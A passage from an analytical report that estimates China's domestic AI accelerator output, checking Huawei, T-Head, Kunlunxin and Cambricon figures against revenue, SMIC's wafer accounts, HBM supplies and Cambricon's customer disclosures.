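The growth rate also depends on whether one counts finished chips or the dies inside them. The number of finished chips rose by 59 percent from 2024 to 2025. The number of dies at least doubled and perhaps nearly tripled, because Huawei was moving to the 910C, which uses two dies. The exact increase depends on how many of the 2024 chips were 910Cs.

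Finally, chips made in one year may reach customers in the next. Patel and colleagues describe their 2024 figure as both production and shipments, but the two are equal only if Huawei's stock of finished chips did not change. They also published in early September, so the last four months of their 2025 figure were a forecast. These issues matter less than the difference between dies and chips, but they could easily explain a gap of 100,000, like the one between Bernstein and SemiAnalysis.

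### Checking the estimates against revenue

Dividing Huawei's reported $7.5 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025 by each estimate gives the average price it would have charged, which is a rough test of the estimates. The table assumes that all the chips were 910Cs in the first two rows and uses the SemiAnalysis study's mix of models in the next two. Its ratings for Huawei come from ChinaTalk. For comparison, it also includes Cambricon's 2025 price and Nvidia's average price for its Hopper generation. The Nvidia figure comes from Jensen Huang's statement, cited by Epoch AI, that 4 million Hopper chips brought in $100 billion.

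| Ascends sold in 2025 | Revenue per chip | Revenue per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | $37,500 | $48,900 |
| 300,000 | $25,000 | $32,600 |
| 700,000 | $10,700 | $15,600 |
| 805,000 | $9,300 | $13,600 |
| *Cambricon, Siyuan 590* | *$8,400* | *$32,400* |
| *Nvidia, Hopper* | *$25,000* | *$25,000* |

If Huawei sold only 200,000 chips, it charged nearly twice as much as Nvidia for the same rated speed. This is hard to believe, given that Epoch AI thinks Huawei's software makes its chips less effective than their ratings suggest. If it sold 805,000, it charged about half as much as Nvidia and less than half as much as Cambricon, which is also odd, since Chinese buyers had few alternatives and were willing to pay Cambricon's price. If Huawei charged the same as Cambricon, it sold about 300,000 chips.

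Huawei's use of its own chips could explain why the two sets of figures differ. SemiAnalysis tries to count every Ascend chip, while revenue should cover only chips sold to others. If Huawei charged those buyers about as much per chip as Cambricon charged its customers, it would have sold around 300,000 chips and kept the other 500,000 for its own use or in storage.

That seems like too many for Huawei's own use alone. One company would have taken about as many accelerators in a year as Cambricon, Hygon and the five newer makers combined have ever shipped. More likely, several things contribute. Huawei may give its largest customers big discounts, some chips may have been waiting for delivery at the end of the year, and the SemiAnalysis count may be somewhat high. The revenue figure is also uncertain, because it comes from the press and Huawei does not publish it. If it includes the servers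 around the chips, the chips themselves sold for even less than the table suggests.

Huawei probably made several hundred thousand Ascend chips in 2025, well above the Commerce Department's figure, but it is unclear whether the total was closer to 400,000 or 800,000. Huawei could narrow the range considerably by publishing either its average price or the number of chips in its own data centres.

### Forecasts for 2026

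Epoch AI arrives at its median estimate of 1.5 million Ascends for 2026 (880,000 H100-equivalents) by working out how much memory Huawei could get from each source and matching it to the chips that could use it:

| Chip | Source of memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
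| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

A year earlier, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis had expected Huawei's output to fall in 2026, to about 300,000 chips if it got no more foreign memory. They thought there would be enough Chinese HBM for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000. Most of the difference between the two output forecasts comes from the 950PR, which doesn't use HBM. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory but thought it unsuitable for leading AI models. The rest comes mainly from the old stockpile, which they expected to run out by the end of 2025.

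The 950PR makes up half of Epoch AI's total, and the figure of 750,000 for that chip is a production target that Tom's Hardware attributes to Huawei. Epoch AI also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends. This supports the estimate somewhat, but both reports may reflect the same internal plan, and companies often miss their plans.

Huawei scheduled the 950DT for the fourth quarter of 2026, so the 320,000 that Epoch AI estimates for that year would all be made near the end of it. Many could still be in a warehouse or in transit on 31 December. If none had shipped by then, Huawei would have made 1.5 million Ascends in 2026 but shipped at most 1.18 million. The difference is equivalent to about 160,000 H100s.

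Revenue gives another check. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, based on orders already received from large Chinese technology companies. Spread over 1.5 million chips, this is $8,000 each, 14 percent less than in 2025 on the SemiAnalysis count. Revenue per chip would fall even though Tom's Hardware also reports that the price of the 950PR has risen by about 20 percent. The chip mix may explain this, since the 950PR is slower than the 910C on ChinaTalk's ratings and has cheaper memory. Per H100-equivalent, Huawei would earn $13,600, the same as in 2025 on the SemiAnalysis count.

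The two years are therefore consistent with each other, which is mildly reassuring because the revenue and unit figures come from different sources. That doesn't explain why Huawei's price per unit of speed is so low in both years. If the high unit counts are right and the price is low because Huawei keeps chips for its own use, it must be keeping a large share of them in 2026 as well.

Errors in the 2026 figure affect the estimate of the national stock more than errors in earlier years. Adding Epoch AI's 1.5 million to the 1.25 million in ChinaTalk's count gives about 2.75 million Ascends made since the start of 2024, together rated as equivalent to 1.58 million H100s. More than half of that total would date from 2026, the year with the least evidence about what Huawei delivered.

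### T-Head and Kunlunxin

Alibaba and Baidu are listed companies, but their chip units are small parts of their groups. As at Huawei, chips a unit supplies to the rest of its group do not count as group sales. These chips can therefore help increase the parents' published revenue without appearing there as chip sales.

The best public figure for T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, comes from unnamed sources close to Alibaba, who told Ma that T-Head had shipped "several hundred thousand" Zhenwu chips in total by early 2026. The chips powered several 10,000-chip clusters in Alibaba Cloud, which served more than 400 clients. Because these clients used Alibaba's cloud, most of them probably rented computing time rather than receiving chips, so "shipped" may largely mean that one part of Alibaba handed chips to another.

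An Omdia analyst quoted by Ma also attributes T-Head's success partly to "massive internal demand". Internal use is therefore a much bigger issue for T-Head than for a company like Cambricon, which sells nearly everything it makes. T-Head's outside sales, even if someone could find figures for them, might be a small fraction of the total.

ChinaTalk's estimate of 470,000 T-Head chips fits the description "several hundred thousand", but so would 300,000 or 700,000. At ChinaTalk's rating of 0.15 H100s per chip, those two figures would be equivalent to 45,000 and 105,000 H100s. The difference of 60,000 is larger than the combined output of the five newer makers, which publish prospectuses and accounts. Alibaba's sources mentioned "multiple" clusters of 10,000 chips, but that only implies a total of at least 20,000, which doesn't narrow the range much and leaves the location of up to 450,000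 chips in ChinaTalk's estimate unexplained.

Even less evidence is available for Kunlunxin. Unlike the figure for T-Head, Ma's "several hundred thousand" for Baidu is not backed by a source close to the company. ChinaTalk estimates 200,000, the lowest number that phrase could describe. Ma's figures are also for "order shipments", which could include chips that customers had ordered but not received. Kunlunxin's chips have a low rating, so even if the true number were twice ChinaTalk's estimate, China's domestic total would rise by only 3 percent.

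A separate stock-market listing would make either unit's chips much easier to count, because the prospectus would show the unit's sales to its parent. ChinaTalk hopes that planned listings by Chinese chip makers will reveal more about their shipments. But if a prospectus gave only revenue, readers would still have to estimate the number of chips from it. A parent can pay its own subsidiary whatever it likes, so dividing internal sales by a market price could give a count that is far too high or too low.

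## What SMIC's revenue shows about chip output

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues reported that SMIC made all the Huawei chips then in high-volume production. Huawei can keep its chip counts private, but SMIC is listed in Shanghai and Hong Kong, so it publishes much more. If SMIC's accounts gave the number of advanced wafers it sold, an analyst could use that to estimate the number of accelerators without relying on the chip makers.

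### What SMIC reports

The 2025 figures below come from SMIC's *Announcement of 2025 Annual Results* (2026), and the quarterly ones from Phoenix Finance's *SMIC's Third-Quarter Revenue and Gross Margin Beat Guidance* (2026):

| | 2025 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $9,327 million | $3,190 million |
| Wafers sold | 9.70 million | 3.03 million |
| Average price per wafer | $907 | about $1,008 |
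| Monthly capacity, wafers | over 1 million | 1.117 million |
| Share of capacity in use | 93.5% | 97.3% |
| Capital spending | $8.4 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Revenue from China | 85.6% | 90.8% |
| Wafer revenue from 12-inch wafers | 77.1% | 78.9% |
| Wafer revenue from smartphones | 23.1% | 14.3% |
| From computers and tablets | 14.8% | 18.3% |
| From consumer electronics | 43.2% | 40.6% |
| From connected devices and wearables | 7.9% | 7.5% |
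| From industry and cars | 11.0% | 19.3% |

SMIC counts wafers in 8-inch equivalents, and a 12-inch wafer, the size used for accelerators, counts as 2.25. The 9.7 million wafers it sold in 2025 equal about 4.3 million 12-inch wafers. Reading the reported figure as 12-inch wafers would overstate SMIC's output by 125 percent.

SMIC also publishes a production, sales and inventory table. The company made 10.13 million wafers in 2025, sold 9.70 million and had 1.60 million in inventory at the end of the year. Unlike Cambricon's table, this one balances to within rounding, but it has a single row, "wafer", for everything from power chips to AI processors.

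SMIC divides its revenue among five applications, none of which is data centres or servers. Revenue from accelerator dies must be in one of them, but SMIC doesn't say which. Computers and tablets would be the natural category, but its revenue grew by only about 5 percent in 2025, or $60 million, while consumer electronics grew by nearly $1 billion. Either SMIC counts accelerators in an unexpected category or it sold fewer of them than analysts think.

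The accounts also don't break down revenue by manufacturing process. Foundries name their processes in nanometres, and a smaller number means denser circuits. Epoch AI describes SMIC's best mass-produced process as 7-nanometre class. But the most advanced entry in SMIC's list of research projects is 28 nanometres, as it is in the list in SMIC's *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026).

When SMIC discusses AI demand, it mostly means demand for chips other than accelerators. Its interim report mentions strong demand for "AI peripheral chips". *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma Jingjing, 2026) quotes its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, on the AI-related products that pushed revenue above forecast, which were specialty memory, controllers and BCD chips, a type often used to manage power. A data centre full of Nvidia accelerators needs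 such parts too, so SMIC's AI revenue can grow without SMIC making more accelerators.

### From wafers to accelerators

Suppose SMIC did publish its advanced wafers. The conversion would be:

*accelerators = wafers × dies per wafer × yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per chip*

The number of dies per wafer depends on geometry. For a wafer of diameter *d* and a die of area *A*, a standard approximation is:

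*dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)*

The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300-millimetre (12-inch) wafer and a die of 700 square millimetres, about the size of those in the Ascend 910C, this gives 101 − 25 = 76. The cuts between dies also take up a little space, so 75 is a reasonable figure.

Packaging yield is the share of assembled chips that work. Epoch AI assumes 80 percent for Huawei. With that assumption, 10,000 wafers produce:

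| Yield | Working dies | Chips with two dies each | Chips with one die each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 150,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| 30% | 225,000 | 90,000 | 180,000 |
| 50% | 375,000 | 150,000 | 300,000 |
| 70% | 525,000 | 210,000 | 420,000 |

The same wafers can therefore produce from 60,000 to 420,000 accelerators. SMIC does not publish its yields, and Patel and colleagues say only that yields are poor on its 7-nanometre processes.

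Die size matters even more than the table suggests, because it also affects yield. If defects fall evenly across a wafer and any defect ruins a die, yield falls exponentially with area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone processor. If 70 percent of those dies worked, the same defect density would leave 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies intact. By the same calculation, yield would be about 16 percent at 700 square millimetres and 35 percent at 400, roughly the size of the Ascend 950's dies.

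A wafer would then produce about 12 working dies of the larger size, enough for roughly 5 two-die chips, or 50 of the smaller size, enough for roughly 20. An analyst who used the 910C's die size to convert 2026 wafers into Ascend 950s would count only a quarter of the chips. Real yields may be better for both sizes, since chip makers can often switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest.

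Some wafers also sit in inventory before they are cut into dies. SMIC's inventory grew by 37 percent in 2025, which the company attributes to building stock in advance. If 1 percent of the year-end inventory carried Ascend dies with a 30 percent yield, SMIC would have had about 160,000 working dies that it had made but not yet sold.

### Why revenue does not give the number of advanced wafers

SMIC's total revenue and total wafer count are known, but they aren't enough to separate advanced wafers from mature ones, which are made on older processes. That would require a price for each type, and SMIC publishes only an average of $907 per 8-inch-equivalent wafer, or $2,041 per 12-inch wafer.

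TSMC's sales to Huawei are one guide to the price of advanced wafers. Epoch AI says Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through another company, and Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million dies. If both figures describe the same purchases and 70 to 80 percent of the dies worked, each wafer cost $9,000 to $10,300. SMIC may charge more because its process is slower, or less because Huawei is an important customer.

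The table shows how many advanced wafers a month would explain SMIC's 2025 revenue at different prices:

| Price of a mature 12-inch wafer | Advanced wafers at $6,000 | Advanced wafers at $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,800 | 21,000 | 11,000 |
| $1,500 | 43,000 | 23,000 |
| $1,200 | 63,000 | 34,000 |

Lowering the assumed price of mature wafers by a sixth, from $1,800 to $1,500, doubles the estimated number of advanced wafers. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have capacity for about 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025, which they called a conservative estimate. That makes the result of 63,000 unlikely but is consistent with the other five results. In all five, mature chips bring in more than half of the revenue, so ordinary price changes for display drivers or car chips can hide a large change in accelerator output.

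Even an accurate count of SMIC's advanced wafers would include more than accelerators, because Huawei's phone processors are made on the same production lines. Patel and colleagues say SMIC gave Ascends a fairly small share of its capacity because small phone dies made better business sense. SMIC can switch a line from one to the other without changing its total wafer output, and with little effect on revenue if both kinds of wafer are priced the same.

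Changes in the average price are not much more informative. Replacing 100,000 mature wafers with advanced ones at $10,000 each would have raised SMIC's average price in 2025 by about 9 percent. Analysts expected Ascend production at SMIC to grow fast that year, but the average price fell by 3 percent. It then rose by about 11 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but SMIC had negotiated higher prices for products in short supply.

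Phone revenue is also a poor guide to how much spare capacity SMIC had for accelerators. It fell by about 10 percent over the same year, but Zhao told investors in November 2026 that SMIC had moved the capacity freed by weak phone and consumer orders to specialty memory and BCD chips, according to IT Home, a Chinese technology news site.

SMIC doesn't split its total capacity or capital spending by process either. Total capacity grew by about 20,000 wafers a month between the second and third quarters of 2026, or 9,000 in 12-inch terms. The added capacity could produce dies for anywhere from zero Ascend 950s a year, if it were all for power chips, to 2.2 million, if it were all advanced capacity with the yields in Epoch AI's example. The upper figure is more than Huawei's estimated output of all Ascends in 2026.

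### The largest customer

Hong Kong requires SMIC to disclose its largest customer's share of revenue, which may be the most useful figure in its accounts. In 2025 that share was 8.0 percent, or about $746 million, and the five largest customers together provided 35.8 percent, or $3.3 billion. SMIC doesn't name them, but if Huawei counts as one customer, it can't have spent more than about $746 million with SMIC that year.

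SMIC's largest customer spent about $750 million, enough to buy 75,000 wafers at $10,000 each. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make about 2.5 million Ascend dies in 2025, which would take 111,000 wafers at a 30 percent yield. Huawei also needed processors for its phones, which Epoch AI says ship in the tens of millions. Processors for 20 million phones would take another 62,000 wafers at a 70 percent yield. The total is 173,000 wafers, or $1.7 billion, more than twice what the largest customer spent.

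Something in this calculation must be wrong. SMIC may charge Huawei less than $5,000 per wafer, or it may have sold far fewer than 2.5 million Ascend dies, perhaps because many were still in SMIC's inventory at the end of the year. Huawei may also buy through several companies that SMIC counts separately. This last explanation is plausible because SMIC's five largest customers together spent enough to cover all of Huawei's needs, and Huawei has bought wafers through another company before. But the accounts can't be used to check it, and they don't confirm the 2.5 million figure.

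### How analysts divide the dies

SMIC's accounts don't give its advanced capacity or how much of it each chip designer gets, so analysts have to estimate both. The 111,000 wafers for Ascends come to about 9,300 a month, or 21 percent of the 45,000 a month that Patel and colleagues estimate for the end of 2025. At a yield of 50 percent, Ascends would take only 12 percent of that capacity. Patel and colleagues expected total advanced capacity to reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

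Patel and colleagues also say that 20,000 wafers a month or fewer would be enough for "millions" of Ascend dies per month. That can't be right, since 20,000 wafers hold only about 1.5 million dies of this size, even if every die works. They probably meant millions per year.

They give no allocation for Cambricon, but we can estimate one roughly from its unit table. If each of the 127,673 units it made in 2025 had a single die of about 700 square millimetres, and the yield was 30 percent, Cambricon needed about 7,100 wafers, or 600 a month. That is about a fifteenth of Huawei's allocation. Cambricon doesn't publish the size or number of its dies, so the true figure could easily be half or double this estimate.

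Small changes in how SMIC allocates its wafers therefore matter far more to Cambricon than to Huawei. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's own factories to free up capacity at SMIC for other designers. If Cambricon got another 1,000 wafers a month, it could make 216,000 more chips a year on the same assumptions, well over its 2025 output. The extra wafers would be about 0.3 percent of SMIC's total.

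### Dies from outside SMIC

SMIC's accounts don't include the 2.9 million TSMC dies that Huawei obtained through a front company, Sophgo. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found TSMC dies in the Ascend 910C.

This stockpile was large enough to supply every Ascend that ChinaTalk counts for 2024 and 2025. The 650,000 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs in that count contain 1.9 million dies, and Huawei would have used about 2.4 million to make them, allowing for losses in packaging. In theory, SMIC could have made no Ascend dies in those two years without changing the number of finished chips.

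If SMIC made 2.5 million dies in 2025, Huawei and its suppliers would have had about 3 million left over at the end of the year, enough for 1.2 million more 910Cs, equivalent to over 900,000 H100s. The surplus may be much smaller, because Patel and colleagues also estimate that with unlimited memory Huawei could have made 1.175 million Ascends in 2025, only 370,000 more than they expected it to make. Either way, a declaration limited to finished accelerators would leave these dies out.

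SMIC's revenue leaves out production at factories linked to Huawei, and this gap is growing. Patel and colleagues say Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chip-making equipment in 2024, nearly as much as the $7.7 billion SMIC spent on all its buildings and equipment that year. They cite reports that these factories' combined production could exceed SMIC's in 2026. The factories weren't yet producing in high volume in September 2025, so the gap probably matters little for earlier years. From 2026 on, SMIC's share of Chinese advanced dies could fall even while its revenue grows.

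SMIC's investments may create a similar gap. It put $2.3 billion into associates (companies it partly owns but doesn't control) in the second and third quarters of 2026, compared with $126 million in all of 2025. Phoenix Finance notes that SMIC did not say which associates received the third-quarter money. Some associates are investment funds, but if any associate makes chips, its wafers won't be in SMIC's revenue or unit table. SMIC records only its share of an associate's profit.

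### The memory limit

A surplus of dies is possible because high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has been scarcer than dies. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with enough HBM, compared with about 300,000 using only Chinese HBM.

Most of the HBM up to that point was foreign. Patel and colleagues count 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. Samsung supplied 11.4 million directly, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of US controls in December 2024 and the date suppliers had to comply.

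Epoch AI uses this stockpile to work out how many more 910Cs Huawei could make in 2026:

| | Million gigabytes |
|---|---|
| 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes | 208 |
| Huawei's assumed share, 80% | 166 |
| Used in 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, including packaging losses | 122 |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 45 |

At 128 gigabytes per chip, and allowing for packaging losses, the remainder is enough for 280,000 910Cs. This estimate assumes Huawei got 80 percent of the stockpile. It falls to 150,000 if the share was 70 percent and rises to 410,000 if it was 90 percent. Epoch AI then adds 150,000 chips because it thinks HBM smuggled in 2025 left part of the stockpile unused.

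The evidence for smuggling comes from the accounts of companies outside mainland China. CoAsia and Faraday, which Epoch AI describes as Samsung distributors, publish monthly revenue, and analysts suspect that sudden jumps came from sales of restricted HBM. Epoch AI treats revenue above the normal level as sales of smuggled memory and divides it by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte to estimate the quantity. It calls the result highly speculative. A price of $30 would halve the estimate, and some of the revenue may have been legitimate.

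As the foreign stockpile runs out, the limit depends increasingly on CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM. DRAM is ordinary computer memory, which manufacturers stack to make HBM. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that CXMT's revenue reached 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, seven times as much as a year earlier. CXMT attributes the growth to higher capacity, faster production and rising DRAM prices.

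Added capacity can explain only a small part of a sevenfold rise in revenue. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to go from about 250,000 wafers a month to 300,000 by the end of 2025, so most of the extra revenue probably came from higher prices.

HBM would make up very little of this total. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026. At 24 gigabytes per stack and $15 per gigabyte, these would be worth $720 million, or about 1 percent of CXMT's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Even at three times that price, doubling HBM output would affect CXMT's revenue less than a modest change in DRAM prices would.

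The number of wafers CXMT sets aside for HBM is a better measure, but it too comes from analysts. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis estimates of 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 30,000 a month at the end of 2026, and it assumes that finishing an accelerator takes five months from the start of its memory wafer. If the increase is steady, only about 40 percent of the HBM wafers that CXMT starts in 2026 end up in chips finished that year.

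### Packaging firms' accounts

Packaging firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, all listed on mainland exchanges, come after the foundry and the memory maker in the supply chain. Every accelerator has to be packaged, whoever made its dies, so a count at this step would include chips with TSMC dies, which don't appear in SMIC's accounts.

The packaging firms' revenue is hard to use for estimating accelerator output because they have spent decades packaging all kinds of chips for outside customers. Packaging and testing cost Cambricon about 3,100 yuan per chip in 2025. At that rate, a million accelerators would bring in about 3.1 billion yuan, probably divided between several companies. Unit counts would be even less helpful, since a cheap power chip and an accelerator can each count as one unit.

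One accelerator could also generate advanced-packaging revenue twice. Patel and colleagues report that JCET and Tongfu are building capacity to stack CXMT's memory into HBM, and this work could bring in revenue separately from joining the memory to the logic dies. Rising packaging revenue would show that activity was growing, but not how many more chips were being packaged.

Equipment makers' accounts offer an earlier signal. Besi, a leading maker of machines that bond dies together, got 27 percent of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45 percent in the fourth quarter, according to Epoch AI. The increase suggests that Chinese firms are preparing to package more complex chips, though buyers can use the machines for other products and may take a long time to reach full production.

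### Which records set a ceiling

A record can put an upper limit on the number of accelerators only if it covers the supply of a part that every chip needs, from all sources, including old stock. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes such a check for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. It compares the advanced wafers, packaging and HBM that their chips would have used each quarter with estimates of supply. It counts parts in the quarter when the makers used them, because the finished chips sell later. The data don't cover any Chinese designers.

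For China, the records differ in what they can support:

| Record | Use | Main condition or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates of SMIC's advanced capacity | Ceiling on dies made by SMIC | Leaves out TSMC dies, stored dies and other factories |
| SMIC's largest-customer share | Ceiling on one customer's wafers | Needs a wafer price, and a buyer that uses only one name |
| SMIC's revenue, prices and capital spending | Trend | Mature chips can cause the same changes |
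| Estimates of all HBM supplies | Ceiling on chips that use HBM | Fresh smuggling raises it |
| CXMT's revenue | Trend | Mostly reflects DRAM prices |
| Packaging firms' revenue | Trend | Combines many kinds of chip |

SMIC's capacity hardly limits how many chips China could have made. If its advanced lines averaged 52,500 wafers a month in 2026 and made only Ascend 950 dies, at the yields in Epoch AI's example, they could supply over 12 million chips, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for all Ascends that year.

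HBM supply sets a much lower ceiling, but only for chips that use HBM. That ceiling would exclude all 750,000 of the 950PRs in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate. If Huawei moved more of its production to chips without HBM, the number of dies could become the limit again, and SMIC's output would matter more.

If SMIC published revenue by process, as TSMC does every quarter, an analyst would need only one wafer price to estimate how many advanced wafers it made. Separating phone processors from accelerators would still take some guesswork.

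## Who bought the chips

An inspector looking for accelerators has to know who bought them, which neither SMIC's accounts nor a chip maker's unit figures show. Cambricon's customer data go back to 2019, but the company publishes much less about its buyers now than it did when it was small.

In December 2022 the Shanghai exchange was reviewing a share sale by Cambricon and had asked about its customers. Cambricon's reply to the exchange lists the five largest customers for each product line, many by name and the rest under codes such as "Company G". The company's annual reports for 2024 and 2025 name no customers at all. The table covers data-centre products, meaning cards, servers and complete clusters:

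| Period | Revenue, million yuan | Share from named buyers | Largest buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 375 | 98% | Commerce bureau of Hengqin, a development zone in Zhuhai |
| 2020 | 412 | 89% | Nanjing city investment company |
| 2021 | 536 | 92% | Kunshan city investment company |
| January to September 2022 | 220 | 50% | "Company G" |
| 2024 | 1,166 | 0% | Unnamed |
| 2025 | 6,477 | 0% | Unnamed |

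Cambricon stopped naming customers in its disclosures as its customer base changed. Until 2021, most of its revenue came from local governments, whose names were already public because they had bought through public tenders. By 2022, internet companies such as Alibaba Cloud were buying cards, and Cambricon used a code for its largest card buyer.

Cambricon's five largest customers in 2025 were mostly different companies from those in 2021, although the top five's share of revenue was similar. DIGITIMES puts that share at 88.6 percent in 2021, 84.9 percent in 2022 and 92.4 percent in 2023. It was 94.6 percent in 2024 and 88.7 percent in 2025. Four of the five largest customers in 2025 were new that year, so at most one can have been on the 2021 list.

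### The case for ByteDance

Cambricon's 2024 annual report shows how much the company depended on one buyer that year:

| Customer in 2024 | Sales, million yuan | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| First | 929.6 | 79.2% |
| Second | 104.3 | 8.9% |
| Third | 44.5 | 3.8% |
| Fourth | 20.2 | 1.7% |
| Fifth | 12.8 | 1.1% |

Cambricon describes the first customer as a long-term partner that bought more in 2024. It says the second was an old customer that had just entered the top five and the fourth was new, which implies that the first was already in the top five in 2023. Cambricon sold only about 91 million yuan of data-centre cards and servers in 2023, so if the first customer was buying cards, its spending grew at least tenfold in 2024.

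Most observers think the customer was ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The Bamboo Works' *Cambricon to raise 700 million* cites Chinese media reports that ByteDance caused the jump in revenue and provided most of it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* calls this widespread speculation but gives evidence for it. ByteDance reportedly bought 20,000 Siyuan 590s, and their share of the 2024 total nearly matches the first customer's share of revenue.

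This match is the best evidence that ByteDance was the first customer, but only if the estimate of 20,000 chips did not come from Cambricon's accounts. Someone who already believed this could have got about 20,000 by taking 79 percent of 25,000. Neither company has confirmed the purchase in the documents these sources cite.

The AI models Cambricon has adapted to its chips may also hint at who its customers are. Its 2025 annual report lists these models, including some from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent but none from ByteDance. However, the list covers open models, which anyone can download, and a large customer with private models would probably adapt them without disclosing it.

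ByteDance is therefore a likely but unproven answer for 2024. It is much harder to say how many chips ByteDance bought in 2025.

### What changed in 2025

Only Cambricon's third-largest customer in 2025, which spent 1,238 million yuan, was an existing customer among the top five. Cambricon calls it a "long-term partner", the phrase it used for its largest customer the year before. Cambricon distinguishes new customers from existing ones that have just entered the top five, so the other four seem to have been first-time buyers.

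Cambricon's largest customer of 2024 was probably its third-largest of 2025. In that case, the customer's spending rose by 33 percent, while its share of Cambricon's revenue fell from 79 to 19 percent. If not, it bought less than the third-largest customer did, because it can't have been one of the four new customers. Either way, it accounted for at most 19 percent of 2025 revenue, equivalent to about 21,000 chips at the average price.

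Wccftech's *Goldman Sachs Forced To Chase After China’s NVIDIA Cambricon*, written when Cambricon's market value had passed $90 billion, still mentions reports that nearly 80 percent of revenue came from ByteDance. That figure fits the 2024 table. It would fit 2025 only if ByteDance was behind about four of the five largest customers:

| Customers that bought for ByteDance | Spending, million yuan | Share of 2025 revenue | Chips at 58,800 yuan each |
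|---|---|---|---|
| Third only | 1,238 | 19% | 21,000 |
| First and third | 2,941 | 45% | 50,000 |
| First to fourth | 5,106 | 79% | 87,000 |
| All five | 5,760 | 89% | 98,000 |

Epoch AI reads the table of customers literally and thinks Cambricon gained a broader set of buyers. It notes that the US government banned exports of Nvidia's H20 to China in 2025, which left Chinese AI companies with few other high-performance chips to buy. The ban is a good explanation for why several companies would place their first orders in the same year, without assuming a hidden buyer.

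But the customer in Cambricon's accounts is the company that pays Cambricon, which may not be the company that uses the chips. Server makers are the most obvious intermediaries. They were Cambricon's largest buyers of data-centre cards and servers for three years in a row:

| Year | Largest buyer of cards and servers | Share of that product line |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Sugon | 81% |
| 2020 | Zhongke Kekong | 41% |
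| 2021 | Inspur | 39% |

If ByteDance ordered servers with Cambricon cards from a new server maker in 2025, Cambricon would have recorded the server maker as a new customer. If two server makers filled the same order, they would have taken two places among Cambricon's top five customers.

Alternatively, the long-term partner of 2024 could have been a server maker working for ByteDance. If ByteDance then started buying directly the following year, it would be one of the "new" customers even though it had already been using Cambricon's chips.

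A new ByteDance subsidiary is a weaker explanation. Cambricon has to report customers under the same control as one customer, so it should have added the subsidiary's purchases to those of any other ByteDance company. A leasing firm or data-centre operator that bought chips for ByteDance's use would count as a separate customer, because ByteDance would not control it.

Even when a chip maker names a customer, it may be unclear who uses the chips. One of Cambricon's named customers in 2022 was Beijing Zhongke Yida, which bought 33 million yuan of cards and servers and another 9 million yuan of cluster equipment in nine months. Cambricon describes Zhongke Yida as a wholesaler and retailer of computer equipment, so the chips may well have ended up with someone else.

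The codes in the 2022 reply let readers track a customer across products and periods, unlike the rankings in the annual reports. "Company G" appears in the lists for cards, edge chips and clusters, and its purchases add up to 67 million yuan. "Company A" appears in three successive periods. The rankings start afresh every year, so "first customer" may mean a different company each time. If Cambricon used permanent codes in its annual reports, readers could tell whether the first customer of 2024 was the third customer of 2025 without learning who it was.

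### Local governments and their tenders

State buyers provided most of Cambricon's revenue before the AI boom. Several cities built public computing centres and bought complete clusters for them, usually through a tender. The first four rows show Cambricon's revenue from each buyer, and the last shows the value of a contract award:

| Buyer | Year | Million yuan | Share of Cambricon's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
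| Hengqin commerce bureau, Zhuhai | 2019 | 207 | 47% |
| Fengdong technology company, Xi'an | 2019 | 81 | 18% |
| City investment company, Nanjing | 2020 | 266 | 58% |
| High-tech investment company, Kunshan | 2021 | 450 | 62% |
| City investment company, Nanjing | 2022 | 501 | Award only |

Cambricon says cities normally approve the budget in the first half of the year, hold the tender in the second, and inspect the finished work in the fourth quarter. The Nanjing company announced its award on 31 October 2022, and the two sides signed the contract on 18 November. Outsiders can therefore learn the buyer, the seller and the price from a tender months before the sale appears in an annual report.

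Cambricon's account of the Nanjing award gives the total price, 500.8 million yuan, but not the number of cards. If the price included 13 percent value-added tax, the total before tax was 443 million yuan. If cards made up a third of that and cost 60,000 yuan each, Nanjing bought about 2,500. If they made up two thirds and cost 30,000 yuan each, it bought about 9,800. A tender's equipment list, which gives the number of servers and the cards in each, would provide the actual count.

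These purchases are small by today's standards. Cambricon's total cluster revenue from 2019 to September 2022 was 1,089 million yuan, less than its third-largest customer spent in 2025. The chips are several generations old, but a complete declaration would include any that still exist.

Cambricon's cluster business continued through 2023 and then seems to have stopped. The growth rates in the 2024 report imply that about 604 million yuan, or 85 percent of 2023 revenue, came from something other than cards, edge chips, licences and the small "other" category, and clusters are the only business that fits. The 2024 revenue table has no row for clusters.

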